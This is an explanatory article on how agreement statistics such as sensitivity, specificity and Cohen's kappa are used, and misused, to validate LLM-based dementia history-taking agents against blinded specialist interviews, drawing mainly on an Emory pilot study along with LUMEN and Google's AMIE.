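# Agreement statistics for validating an AI interviewer against blinded specialist interviews in dementia diagnosis

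## How an AI interviewer is compared with a dementia specialist

An AI interviewer for dementia is a program built on a large language model that asks a patient with suspected dementia about symptoms and follows up on the answers. Researchers also call it a conversational agent. One way to test it is to have a specialist (a clinician trained in dementia diagnosis) interview the same patients without knowledge of the agent's interviews. Researchers then count how often the two interviews produced the same findings. Agreement statistics summarise that count. Some are plain percentages, while others, such as Cohen's kappa, correct for matches expected by chance.

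### Why the history matters

Dementia is a decline in memory, language, reasoning or behaviour severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause; others include vascular disease, dementia with Lewy bodies and frontotemporal dementia. Doctors can scan the brain and measure proteins in blood or spinal fluid, but they learn how a person has changed mainly by asking. The answers make up the patient's history, which covers what went wrong first, how quickly it got worse and whether the person still manages money, medicines and cooking. Some symptoms also help to separate one cause from another; visual hallucinations and acting out dreams during sleep, for instance, point towards dementia with Lewy bodies.

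NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines for England, recommends taking a history from the person with suspected dementia and, if possible, from someone who knows that person well. It also warns doctors not to rule out dementia solely because of a normal score on a cognitive test. *The role of general practitioners in dementia diagnosis* (Cronin, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen guidelines and consensus statements from Europe, the Americas and Asia. All of them included a detailed history and the involvement of an informant, a relative or friend who reports on the patient's symptoms. Informants are useful because patients may have limited insight into their own decline. For example, patients cannot report repeating a question if they have forgotten asking it. The guidelines gave much less detail on how to question the informant, and only three specified a conversation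 apart from the patient.

*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic memory clinics have one or two hours available, compared with 20 minutes or less in a primary care visit, but that the average wait for a memory clinic in the United States is more than a year. *Agentic AI for Scaling Diagnosis and Care in Neurodegenerative Disease* (2025) proposes gathering the history before the visit. A scheduler who notes a memory complaint would connect the patient with a voice agent, possibly by telephone, and an AI model could then interpret the history to support the doctor's decision. Breithaupt and colleagues, most of them at Emory University in Atlanta, built and tested a system only for gathering the history.

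### The Emory study

The Emory agent works through about thirty topics, including memory, language, empathy and movement. Dementia specialists adapted the questions from a toolkit that a statewide group of Alzheimer's disease centers had made for primary care. Each topic has one main question and three or four follow-ups, and the patient's answer determines which come next. The memory topic opens with "Have you noticed any recent problems with your memory?" If the patient says yes, the agent asks for an example, then about misplaced items, reliance on notes, forgotten conversations and repeated questions, then how long the trouble has lasted and whether it has made any activities harder. If the patient says no, the agent asks again, naming those specific problems in case the patient misunderstood, and leaves the topic only after a second no.

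The AI interviewer uses Whisper to convert the patient's speech into text, Claude 3.5 to compose the next question, and Kokoro to turn that question into speech. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 in 2024, so the results are for an interviewer running on a model that is now several generations old. Because people with cognitive impairment often speak slowly and need time to remember, the interviewer allows up to five seconds of silence before speaking, and up to ten after harder questions. It addresses the patient first but also accepts answers from the informant. If the conversation wanders, it makes one polite attempt per question to return to the topic.

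Breithaupt and colleagues tried two ways of giving the model its script, with fifteen patients each. In full-script prompting, the model received all the topics at once. It tended to pack several questions into one turn, and in one interview it asked about empathy and then scams before the patient could answer the first question. In sequential prompting, the model received one topic at a time. This produced more clarifying questions, but the model had to output a set phrase to reach the next topic, and when it did so at the wrong moment or not at all, it skipped topics or got stuck. One interview went on so long that the participant gave up. These are failures of elicitation (getting the patient or informant to disclose whether a symptom is present), and they can happen even if the model's knowledge of dementia is good.

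The agent only elicits symptoms. In *Towards Conversational Patient History-Taking*, presented at the dialogue research conference SIGDIAL, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2026) state that it "produces no diagnosis, score, or recommendation". Its output is a transcript for a clinician to read. They argue that its errors are therefore missed or inappropriate questions rather than invented clinical conclusions. That is a real safeguard, although a question the agent never asked could still mislead a doctor who relies on the transcript. Because the agent gives no diagnosis to mark as right or wrong, the study can compare only the symptoms that came out in conversation.

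The patients came from a large urban cognitive neurology clinic. The team interviewed 35 people but excluded the first five because the original script, which consisted mainly of yes/no questions, drew very short answers and needed substantial rewriting. Of the 30 analysed, 20 were women, and ages ranged from 47 to 89, with a mean of 72. Twenty-three were White, six Black and one Asian. An informant, typically a spouse or adult child, accompanied 18 of them, including every patient who could not live fully independently because of cognitive difficulties. All 30 were already suspected of having dementia, so the study includes no healthy older people or ordinary primary care patients.

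Each patient spoke with the agent first, in a private room at the clinic, beside the informant if there was one. The specialist interview followed on the same day or up to three months later. Specialists worked in their usual way, without a prescribed list of questions. They were blinded, meaning they did not know what the agent had asked or what the patient had answered, so they could not simply confirm the agent's findings. The agent's interview always came first because it would in practice, but a first interview can change what people disclose in a second. The patient's presence can also change what an informant discloses.

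The agent's interviews were also longer. In the 22 pairs with recorded durations, they took a median of 46 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for the history-taking part of the specialist's visit. The agent tries to ask every question, while a specialist with 25 minutes chooses among them.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, has 24 pairs of interviews from 30 patients. Five patients rescheduled their clinic appointments without the study team's knowledge, so nobody recorded their interviews with the specialist, and one specialist was not blinded to the patient's answers to the agent. The January 2026 revision has 25 pairs, as does *A Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, a neurology conference abstract by Breithaupt, Nelson and colleagues on the same pilot. In two of the pairs, the patient already had a diagnosis from another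 clinic and the specialist went over the symptoms only briefly. Breithaupt and colleagues included those two pairs when they calculated accuracy but excluded them when they counted symptoms that an interviewer had failed to raise, so some of their results are based on 22 or 23 pairs.

### From two conversations to one table

To compare the two interviews, annotators read each transcript and label each symptom. In the Emory study, a cognitive neurologist and a trained annotator labelled 32 symptoms, which two cognitive neurologists had chosen as especially useful for diagnosis and care. Each symptom in each patient receives two labels, one from the agent's interview and one from the specialist's, which form a symptom pair. Because some answers are too vague to label as present or absent, and some symptoms never come up, the basic table includes only the pairs in which both interviews gave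 a clear answer.

In an invented example, the specialist and the agent each interview the same ten patients about one symptom, disturbed sleep. Both find it in three patients, and both find it absent in four. Only the specialist finds it in two patients, and only the agent finds it in one.

| | Specialist: present | Specialist: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: present** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
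| **Agent: absent** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Raw agreement is the share of symptom pairs with identical labels. Here, the agent and the specialist agreed on three findings of "present" and four of "absent", or seven of the ten pairs (70%). Raw agreement doesn't assume that either interviewer is correct, so swapping the two would not change it.

Sensitivity and specificity require a reference standard, the finding that the researchers treat as correct. If the specialist's finding is the standard, sensitivity is the share of symptoms the specialist labels present that the agent also labels present, here three out of five, or 60%. Specificity is the corresponding share for absent symptoms, four out of five, or 80%. An agent with low sensitivity misses symptoms that patients have, and one with low specificity reports symptoms that they do not have. If the agent's finding were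 the standard instead, the same interviews with the same ten patients would give a sensitivity of 75% (three out of four) and a specificity of 67% (four out of six).

Prevalence is the share of patients in the study who have a given symptom. It also depends on whose interviews are used, and in this example it is 50% by the specialist's and 40% by the agent's. Prevalence in a study can be very different from prevalence in the population. Nearly everyone referred to a memory clinic has memory problems, while delusions are much less common there, and this difference in prevalence has large effects on any statistic that corrects for chance.

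This table describes a single symptom, but such a table can also pool many. For their main results, Breithaupt and colleagues pooled all symptoms from all patients, so each patient contributed many pairs to the same table. In successive accounts of the study, they reported sensitivities of 81% to 84% and specificities of 91% to 100%, but they changed the reference standard between accounts.

Such figures are meant to establish reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, meaning whether measuring the same patient again, or having another person do it, gives the same result. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture, in this case the patient's actual symptoms. High raw agreement is compatible with poor validity. For example, a patient who is embarrassed about seeing people who are not there may deny it to both the agent and the specialist.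 Both interviews then yield the label "absent", which counts as agreement even though both labels are wrong. Sensitivity and specificity are meant to measure validity, but they are only as good as the reference standard. Here that standard is the specialist's interview, which is limited because it is a single conversation on one day with a patient who may not remember their symptoms.

### Comparable systems

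The system most similar to the Emory agent is LUMEN (Large Language Model for Understanding and Monitoring Elderly Neurocognition), which researchers at Newcastle University and partner institutions are developing. LUMEN gathers the patient's history from the carer and produces a structured summary for the memory clinic. *LUMEN* (Tang, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes an early prototype, for which 130 clinicians helped identify diagnostic priorities. *Automating collateral histories in dementia* (Harrison, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the system more fully. Clinicians wrote six vignettes, one each for four types of dementia, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. The team used these to make 54 artificial dialogues, half role-played by clinicians and half generated by GPT-4. A language model summarised each dialogue, a fixed set of rules assigned the summary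 to a diagnostic category, and two clinicians independently rated every dialogue.

Kappa between the rules and the clinicians' averaged ratings was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it measures something narrower than the Emory comparison does. The clinicians and the software worked from the same dialogues, so kappa measures whether they interpreted the same text similarly. It does not measure whether a real carer, questioned separately by LUMEN and by a doctor, would have reported the same symptoms to both. Harrison and colleagues caution that their findings do not show diagnostic performance in the real world.

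A clinic study (NCT07347431) is under way. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Large Language Model for Understanding and Monitoring Elderly Neurocognition (LUMEN)*, the plan is to recruit 20 to 30 pairs of patients and carers and eight to ten clinicians, mainly to learn whether LUMEN is usable and acceptable. Kappa between LUMEN's output and the clinicians' assessments is listed as an exploratory analysis. According to the Health Research Authority's summary, *LUMEN Clinical Feasibility and Qualitative Assessment*, carers use the tool after a routine memory clinic appointment, the reverse of the order at Emory. Patient.info lists a start date of 19 March 2026 and estimated completion on 31 December 2026.

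Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has gone further into everyday care, though not for dementia. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults described their complaint to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched in real time, ready to intervene. No chat met the criteria for stopping it. Unlike the Emory agent, AMIE offers possible diagnoses. Its list included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to see their doctor, and its first suggestion was right for 56%.

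Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. There was also no blinded second interview, because the clinic's doctors received AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment. Independent raters compared AMIE's lists of diagnoses with the doctors' lists, without knowing which was which, and found them similar in quality, but the doctors had been free to draw on AMIE's. The doctors' access to AMIE's output could also have affected the 90% figure. A panel that had not seen that output established each final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, but in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test supported it. A doctor who had read AMIE's suggestions could have entered one of them in the chart, where it would later count as the correct answer.

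## What two separate interviews of one patient can show

Unlike the doctors in the AMIE study, the Emory specialists had not read the AI's output before they met their patients, so each patient gave two accounts of the same symptoms to interviewers who could not copy each other. Saying that the agent "works" can mean at least five different things, and a match between agent and specialist is direct evidence for only one of them.

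### Five claims about an AI interviewer

Cook and Beckman's *Current Concepts in Validity and Reliability for Psychometric Instruments* treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the instrument that produced it. The same interviews can therefore be good evidence for one claim about an agent and poor evidence for another.

A second agent interview with the same patient might not bring out the same symptoms, because language models vary their wording from one run to the next and, in the Emory script, each answer determines which question follows. Testing repeatability requires the agent to interview each patient twice and a measure of agreement between the two interviews. Each Emory patient spoke to the agent only once, so the results provide only indirect evidence of repeatability, based on the fact that findings that varied at random between interviews could not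 closely match a specialist's.

The Emory comparison uses blinded specialist interviews to directly test the claim that the agent finds what specialists find. Agreement statistics are the natural way to report the result.

Showing that the agent's findings are true is harder, because it requires a better source than another conversation. Depending on the symptom, that source could be an informant questioned alone, medical records, an overnight sleep study or several months of follow-up. A specialist's agreement with the findings is evidence that they are true only to the extent that the agent and the specialist tend to make different mistakes.

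To claim that the agent can substitute for a specialist, researchers must also know how often two specialists disagree about the same patient. If the agent and a specialist agree on 80% of patients, that might match the agreement between two specialists or be much lower. Researchers can only find out by having a second specialist interview the same patients separately.

Finally, a study that claims the agent improves diagnosis must compare doctors who have the agent's transcript with doctors who don't, preferably with patients allocated at random, on an outcome such as the share of correct diagnoses. Agreement with specialists cannot support this claim, because the agent's benefit also depends on where it is used. An agent that matched specialists perfectly might add nothing in a memory clinic, where the specialist asks the same questions anyway, but greatly help a family doctor with 20 minutes.

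In a conference abstract on the Emory pilot, Breithaupt and colleagues conclude that conversational agents can elicit symptoms "with performance comparable to specialists". The full paper, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, describes the results as proof of concept "rather than evidence of equivalence to clinician assessment". The paper's wording is better supported, because no patient in the accuracy comparison had blinded interviews with two specialists. The study therefore has no measure of how well specialists agree with each other, which is needed to judge whether the agent is "comparable".

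*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* also infers accuracy from agreement. It tested AI interviews based on the psychiatric manual DSM-5 against the diagnoses that participants said clinicians had given them. Measured by kappa, the AI interview agreed with these reported diagnoses better than questionnaires did for major depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder, and about equally well for five other conditions. The paper concludes that the interview's diagnostic validity matches or exceeds that of the questionnaires. But each participant supplied both the interview answers and the diagnosis. People who have been told they have bipolar disorder may describe themselves in its terms, which would raise kappa even if the diagnosis was wrong.

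### When both interviewers make the same mistake

Two invented examples show how much agreement and accuracy can differ. In each, 50 of 100 patients have a certain symptom, and no patient without the symptom reports it.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 patients with the symptom deny it to everyone who asks, out of embarrassment or because they don't remember it. The agent and the specialist find it in the same 30 patients and record it as absent in the same 70. Raw agreement is 100%, and kappa is 1, its highest possible value. Each interviewer has found only 30 of the 50 cases, a sensitivity of 60%. If the researchers used the specialist's findings as the reference standard, they would report a sensitivity of 100% for the agent.

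Now suppose that the agent makes no mistakes and finds all 50 cases, while the specialist misses ten. The two interviews agree on 90 patients. Given how often each interviewer finds the symptom, 50 matches would be expected by chance. The interviewers achieved 40 of the 50 further matches that were possible, so kappa is 0.8. With the specialist as the reference standard, the ten cases that only the agent found count as false alarms. The specialist recorded the symptom as absent in 60 patients and the agent agreed on only 50 of them, so the agent's apparent specificity is 83%. Kappa would also be 0.8 if the agent had missed the ten cases and the specialist had found them all, so it does not show which interviewer is better.

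Whether we can infer anything about accuracy from agreement depends on how often both interviewers miss the same patients. In the next table, both interviewers always have a sensitivity of 60%, and only the overlap between their misses changes.

| Patients missed | Both find it | Only one finds it | Neither finds it | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 20 each, independently | 18 | 24 | 58 | 0.43 |
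| A different 20 each | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.05 |

Disagreement between the two interviews is more informative than agreement. If the symptom has not changed between the interviews and the annotators have labelled both transcripts correctly, every mismatch means that one of the interviewers was wrong. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least the share of mismatched pairs. High agreement does not set an upper limit on their sum.

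Shared mistakes are likely in dementia. Patients who are unaware of their decline will deny it to any interviewer, and twelve of the 30 Emory patients came without an informant who might have corrected them. Dementia specialists adapted the agent's questions, so the agent may also ask poorly about symptoms that specialists tend to ask about poorly.

### Why two accounts differ

In *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009), two raters separately interviewed each of 30 patients on the same day and scored the severity of the patient's depression. Independent assessors then used the videotapes, the transcripts and the raters' own explanations to identify the main reason for each discrepancy. In 39% of cases, the raters had attached different significance to what they observed. In 30%, they had asked different questions and so obtained different information. They had applied different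 scoring criteria in 27% and had noticed or remembered different things in 4%. These reasons account for all the discrepancies, so none was attributed mainly to real change in the patient, as expected for interviews on the same day.

About two-thirds of those discrepancies came from how the interviewers judged the patient rather than how they asked questions. At Emory, the interviewers' judgements matter less because annotators label the symptoms in both transcripts. The remaining differences should mostly reflect what the patient and the informant disclosed, which is what a test of elicitation should measure. Mismatches can still have several other causes, and each requires a different study design.

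| Source of disagreement | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Change in the patient | A short interval between the interviews |
| Recall prompted by the first interview | Random order, with half the patients seeing the specialist first |
| Informant candour | Separate interviews with the informant |
| Questioning by the agent | A repeat agent interview with the same patient |
| Labelling | Two annotators working independently on one transcript |

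A more drastic solution is to record one interview and have several people rate it. *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations*, the design paper for a study of disability assessments, does this because a recorded patient cannot change between ratings. It would not help here because the agent's questions are what is being tested. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview*, a study of personality disorder interviews, argues generally for two live interviews because they show directly how consistent the findings would be under clinical conditions.

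### Order and interval

Breithaupt and colleagues defend always putting the agent first because this "mirrors the intended deployment", but they acknowledge that the agent's questions may have set patients and informants thinking, or prompted them to ask relatives about family history, so that they had more to tell the specialist. This would make the agent look worse than it was.

A first interview can also have the opposite effect. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 adults had the same psychiatric interview twice. On the opening question about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, 11 people changed their answer from yes to no and only two from no to yes. For psychotic symptoms, the numbers were six and zero, and for mania, 11 and three. The questions covered the person's whole life, so recovery can't explain these changes.

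One possible explanation is that people answer more freely the first time. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, review evidence that reports of negative moods start high and then fall, and that people asked repeatedly about anxiety come to apply a stricter standard before saying yes. The evidence is mixed, as shown by the title of a paper by Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022), *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*. Both papers concern frequent surveys of people's current state, which are very different from a dementia history, so they give a reason to check for an order effect but little indication of its size.

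At Emory, more symptoms appeared in the second interview than disappeared. The first version of the paper, which used the specialist as the reference standard, reports a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 90.8%. Reconstructing the counts from these percentages and their published margins of error gives 25 symptoms found only in the specialist's interview and nine found only in the agent's. The first interview could have prompted patients to recall more symptoms in the second, or the specialist could have been better at eliciting them. The study can't separate these explanations because the specialist always interviewed second.

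Randomizing the order of the interviews would separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of going second. In an invented example, the specialist finds six more symptoms per 100 than the agent when the agent goes first, but only two more when the specialist goes first. If going second helps both interviewers equally, the specialist's own advantage is the average of the two figures, which is four, and going second adds another two. But going second may not help both equally, because a patient who has just seen a specialist may have heard a diagnosis and an explanation of the symptoms. Researchers could reduce that problem by holding the agent's interview after the specialist has taken the history but before the specialist discusses the findings.

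The Emory defence of the fixed order is sound if the aim is to evaluate the whole pathway, because anything the agent helps a patient remember in time for the appointment then counts as a benefit. In a comparison of two interviewers, the fixed order is a common weakness. *Administering the MADRS by telephone or face-to-face*, a study of a depression scale, cites advice from the researcher Lee Robins to reverse the order for a random part of the sample and keep the interval short. The study's interviewers telephoned patients within four days of the face-to-face interview, but never reversed the order.

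At Emory, the two interviews were up to three months apart. Breithaupt and colleagues argue that a clinically meaningful change in that time is unlikely unless the patient has a rapidly progressive dementia, because Alzheimer's disease and related conditions progress slowly. They accept that some symptoms may have changed. Their argument is convincing for memory loss but less so for anxiety, disturbed sleep or falls, which can begin or stop within weeks.

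If the interval is very short, people who remember the first interview may try to give consistent answers or deliberately give different ones, as *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* points out. Many patients with dementia will soon forget what they told the agent, but their informants will not. Using the same interval of a few days for everyone would at least avoid mixing pairs of interviews where the main concern is memory of the first interview with pairs where it is change in the patient.

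### What informants held back

People do not tell every interviewer the same things. In *Beyond Detection*, a study of clinicians' views on mental health monitoring, one clinician recalled a patient who denied suicidal thoughts to a research assistant but disclosed them to the clinician in a session, although both used the same measure.

At Emory, Breithaupt and colleagues also observed that some informants in the agent's interview went along with the patient's account even when they seemed to disagree, or held back corrections to avoid conflict. These informants often gave the specialist conflicting information later. Some told the study team that they did not want to upset their relative in an interview that no doctor would use, but felt they had to speak up with the specialist.

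The researchers attribute this largely to the patient's presence and plan a telephone version in which the agent questions patient and informant separately. But specialists also usually question the two together, so the patient's presence alone cannot explain why informants were more open with the specialist. The informants' own explanation was that the agent's interview was for research, while the specialist's was for care. If so, informants might be more open with an agent whose transcript goes to their relative's doctor, even with the patient beside them. A study could test this by independently varying whether informants are interviewed alone and whether they are told that the doctor will read the transcript. A member of the study team also sat in on every agent interview, which may have inhibited some people further.

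Breithaupt and colleagues think the number of turns each person took reflects the informants' reticence. With the specialist, patients took about 1.5 turns for every informant turn (an average of 82 against 52). With the agent, they took nearly 3. In the version of the agent that received its script one topic at a time, patients averaged 58 turns and informants 20.

Counting turns exaggerates how much less informants said to the agent, because everyone took longer turns with the agent, which waited longer before replying. Multiplying the average number of turns by their average length gives a rough word total. Informants spoke about 1,030 words to the specialist, 900 to the topic-by-topic agent and 620 to the agent that received its whole script at once. Patients spoke about 1,070 words to the specialist, and 2,270 and 1,510 to the two agents respectively. The balance moved towards the patient,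 but much of the shift came from patients talking more. How much an informant says is also a weak indicator of candour, since a single sentence can reveal a delusion. The informants' remarks to the study team are better evidence of candour.

### Questioning and interviews that ended early

A patient can give two interviewers different answers to the same questions. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, changes in what participants reported accounted for 73% of the mismatched diagnoses under DSM-5 and 92% under ICD-11. An AI interviewer and a specialist would therefore sometimes disagree, however good the AI interviewer was.

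Repeating the agent interview with the same patient shows how much of the disagreement between agent and specialist would arise without a change of interviewer. For example, if an agent interview and a specialist interview disagree on 15% of symptoms, and two agent interviews disagree on 10%, most of the disagreement would have arisen anyway. If the two agent interviews disagree on only 2%, the change of interviewer accounts for much more of it. These figures are hypothetical because the Emory study had no repeat interviews.

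Repeat interviews would also show whether the agent fails at the same points each time. Eleven of the 30 agent interviews ended early, seven of them because the agent mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. Two patients gave up after more than an hour, and staff ended two interviews because the patient had to leave for the clinic appointment.

The agreement statistics hardly reflect these failures. When an interview stops halfway, the agent never asks about the remaining symptoms, and the basic table excludes any symptom without a clear answer in both interviews. The patient still contributes the symptoms from the first half, where the agent may have done well. Agreement then describes how the agent performs on the questions it reaches, but a clinic would also have to deal with the 37% of interviews that stopped early. Researchers should report early endings beside the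 agreement figures and give the reason for each, since a software fault and an exhausted patient call for different remedies.

### Dividing the variation among its sources

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each source of variation contributes to a set of measurements. As *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* explains, researchers who use it refer to these sources as facets. In a study of interviews, the facets might be the interviewer and the occasion. If the measurement is the number of symptoms found in each interview, the total variance (a measure of how widely the numbers spread) is a sum:

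total variance = patients + interviewers + occasions + interactions and remaining error

The patient component is the variation researchers want, because patients really differ in how many symptoms they have. The interviewer component is large if one interviewer finds more symptoms than another in nearly every patient. An interaction is a difference that depends on the combination of patient and interviewer, as when an agent does well with talkative patients and badly with quiet ones.

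In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, psychiatrists rated how much people claiming disability could still work. Ratings for the claimant's last job had a total variance of 1,092, of which 414 came from differences between claimants, 263 came from consistent differences between psychiatrists, and 415 was unexplained. Reliability is the claimants' share, 414 divided by 1,092, or 0.38. In a second study, the psychiatrists' share fell from 24% to 7%, but reliability rose only to 0.47 because 46% of the variance was still unexplained. Making interviewers equally strict on average does little for reliability if they still disagree about individual people.

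When an interview takes place may matter less than who answers. In *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others*, participants rated quality of life in states of increasing cognitive impairment at three interviews. On average, ratings differed negligibly between interviews. Interactions between the occasion and the other facets contributed less than 5% of the variance, while the interaction between persons and raters contributed between 14% and 21%. However, these were ratings of described health states, not reports of a patient's own symptoms.

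The method can separate the effects only of factors that the design varies. *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, a study of doctors performing heart scans, could not estimate the effect of the occasion because that would have meant repeating the whole test. The Emory study has this problem more severely. The agent always conducted the first interview and a specialist always conducted the second, so the effect of the interviewer cannot be separated from the effect of the occasion.

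Separating them fully would require two interviews with the agent and two with specialists for each patient, in varying order. At the median lengths recorded at Emory, the four interviews would take almost two and a half hours, which is too long for many people with dementia. It would be more realistic to give every patient one interview of each kind, in random order, and ask randomly chosen subgroups to do a third, some with the agent and some with a second specialist.

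### Blinding the specialist and blinding the annotators

Blinding the specialists keeps the two conversations independent. It does not guarantee that the annotators, who label the transcripts later, also work blind.

Labelling involves a lot of judgement. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians rated recordings of simulated psychiatric interviews, and pairs who had watched the same recording disagreed in 35.5% of comparisons. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, clinicians who diagnosed identical written cases reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48, a measure that corrects for chance much as kappa does. Psychiatric ratings are probably harder than deciding whether a patient reported a fall, but dementia transcripts also contain ambiguous passages. An annotator who has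 just read in the specialist's transcript that a patient sees strangers in the house may label a vague remark to the agent about "visitors" as a hallucination. The labels then match because the annotator had read the specialist's transcript, and the agent gets credit for a symptom it did not clearly elicit.

Breithaupt and colleagues describe blinding only the specialists. The same two annotators labelled both sets of transcripts, and for the revised accuracy figures they compared the agent's transcript with the specialist's to reach a consensus finding. This comparison can produce a better reference standard, but it requires the annotators to see both interviews, so they cannot be blind to either.

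A study can both measure agreement and decide which finding was correct if it does these in order. Annotators first label each transcript on its own, with names removed. The researchers either shuffle the files so that a patient's two interviews do not come up together or give the two interviews to different annotators. Annotators will often recognise the agent from its phrasing, but they will not know what the same patient said in the other interview. The researchers calculate agreement from the final labels before the annotators read the two transcripts side by side to decide which finding was correct.

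## Turning transcripts into labels, including symptoms nobody asked about

Before anyone compares a patient's two transcripts, annotators have to decide what each conversation established about each symptom. This is difficult when an interviewer didn't ask about a symptom or the patient didn't answer with a clear yes or no. At Emory, more than half of the symptoms on the list never came up in the specialists' conversations. How researchers treat these missing symptoms can change the agent's measured sensitivity by 16 percentage points on the same transcripts.

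### A guidebook and six labels

Labelling starts with a guidebook that defines each symptom and what counts as evidence for it. The guidebook also needs rules for awkward cases. For example, a patient may deny getting lost while his wife describes two occasions on which he did, or someone who says "I'm slower than I was" could mean walking, thinking or both. Without such rules, annotators will make up their own, and they may read the agent's transcripts more or less generously than the specialist's.

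The two Emory annotators gave every symptom in every transcript one of six labels. Where they differed, they discussed the passage until they agreed. Breithaupt and colleagues give these totals for the 25 pairs of interviews in the January 2026 version:

| Label | When it applies | Agent | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Patient or informant reports the symptom | 208 | 171 |
| Absent | The symptom comes up and they deny it | 371 | 134 |
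| Ambiguous | They discuss it, but the answer stays unclear | 83 | 73 |
| Past history | It has resolved, or treatment controls it | 11 | 18 |
| Asked but unanswered | The interviewer asks and gets no answer | 10 | 1 |
| Not discussed | Nobody raises it | 192 | 478 |
| **Total** | | **875** | **875** |

Dividing the 875 labels for each set of interviews by 25 patients gives 35 symptoms per patient. The SIGDIAL slides also give 35, but the text of the paper gives 32, which would produce only 800 labels. The conference abstract's figure of about 70 includes every symptom the agent's questions cover, from which the specialists chose the ones to label. Anyone recalculating the results should use 35.

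The distinction between "absent" and "not discussed" matters most for what follows. A patient's statement that she has not fallen is a finding. If nobody mentioned falls, there is no finding, and she may have fallen recently.

### What the annotators' kappa measures

Breithaupt and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 to 0.73 between the two annotators, who read the same transcripts. That kappa does not measure agreement between the agent and the specialist. An agent that elicited nothing useful could still produce transcripts that two people label identically.

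The annotators' kappa affects the main comparison, however. If patients told the agent and the specialist exactly the same things, and a different annotator labelled each transcript, the labels would match only as often as two annotators match on a single transcript. Kappa between the interviews would be about 0.73, even though the agent had missed nothing. Discussing the differences removes many careless errors, so the final Emory labels are probably more consistent than this. Measuring how much more consistent they are would require a second pair of annotators to label the transcripts and reach their own consensus.

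Separate annotator kappas for the agent's transcripts and the specialist's would help, because scripted questions may draw answers that are easier to label. A kappa for the clear findings alone would also help, because it is usually easy to see that nobody mentioned tremor, and many easy decisions can raise a kappa calculated over all six labels.

It can be hard to judge even whether a topic was covered. In a separate check on five of the agent's interviews, two people rated whether the agent had covered each topic in its script fully, partly or not at all. They agreed 76% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.64). An interview can touch on a topic without reaching the particular symptom on the annotator's list, so the guidebook also needs a rule for partial coverage.

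Raters also differ in how readily they decide that an interview gave too little information to rate a symptom. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, raters of simulated psychiatric interviews could mark such items "not assessable". Three senior psychiatrists set the correct ratings. The clinicians' most common rating was wrong on 69 items, and on 44 of these it was "absent" or "present" when the senior psychiatrists had chosen "not assessable". GPT-5.1, one of the two most accurate language models in the study, tended to make the opposite mistake, marking symptoms "not assessable" when the senior psychiatrists considered them absent.

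Some of that difference arose because the clinicians watched recordings while the model read transcripts, which do not show a flat facial expression or restless movement. But on the items that do not depend on observation, GPT-5.1 still chose "not assessable" for 19.4%, compared with 11.4% for the clinicians' most common ratings. If dementia transcripts are similar, human annotators will sometimes rate a symptom "present" or "absent" on thin evidence, and a language model will rate more symptoms "not assessable". One safeguard is to require annotators to copy the sentence that supports each "present" or "absent" rating.

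### Why three-quarters of the pairs drop out

The Emory accuracy figures exclude every pair without a clear finding. Reconstructing the counts from the January percentages and their margins of error gives about 227 of the 875 pairs (26%), 139 with the symptom present according to the reference standard and 88 with it absent.

Losing the other 74% of pairs would reduce precision but cause no bias if they resembled the pairs that remained. Data are "missing completely at random" when the chance that a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself or to anything else about the case. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) generalises a kappa for several raters to cases where a subject can belong to more than one category. It notes that its formulas for missing ratings rely on the ratings being missing completely at random, because they treat the available ratings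 as representative of the full set.

With 25 minutes for the history, specialists ask about symptoms when they expect an informative answer, and patients bring up what troubles them, so the symptoms left out are not random. The label totals fit this account. The agent recorded somewhat more symptoms as present than the specialists did (208 against 171) but nearly three times as many as absent (371 against 134). A further reconstruction shows the selection more directly. The agent had recorded the symptom as present in 51% of the 227 pairs that entered the accuracy figures, compared with 26% of its other 352 clear findings.

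This selection can make the agent look more accurate than it is. In an invented example, 100 patients have a symptom, obvious in 50 and subtle in 50. The agent finds 90% of the obvious cases and half of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 70%. The specialist raises the symptom with 40 of the obvious cases and only ten of the subtle ones, and gets the right answer every time. Only those 50 patients enter the comparison. Among them, the agent finds 36 of the 40 obvious cases and five of the ten subtle ones, for a sensitivity of 82%.

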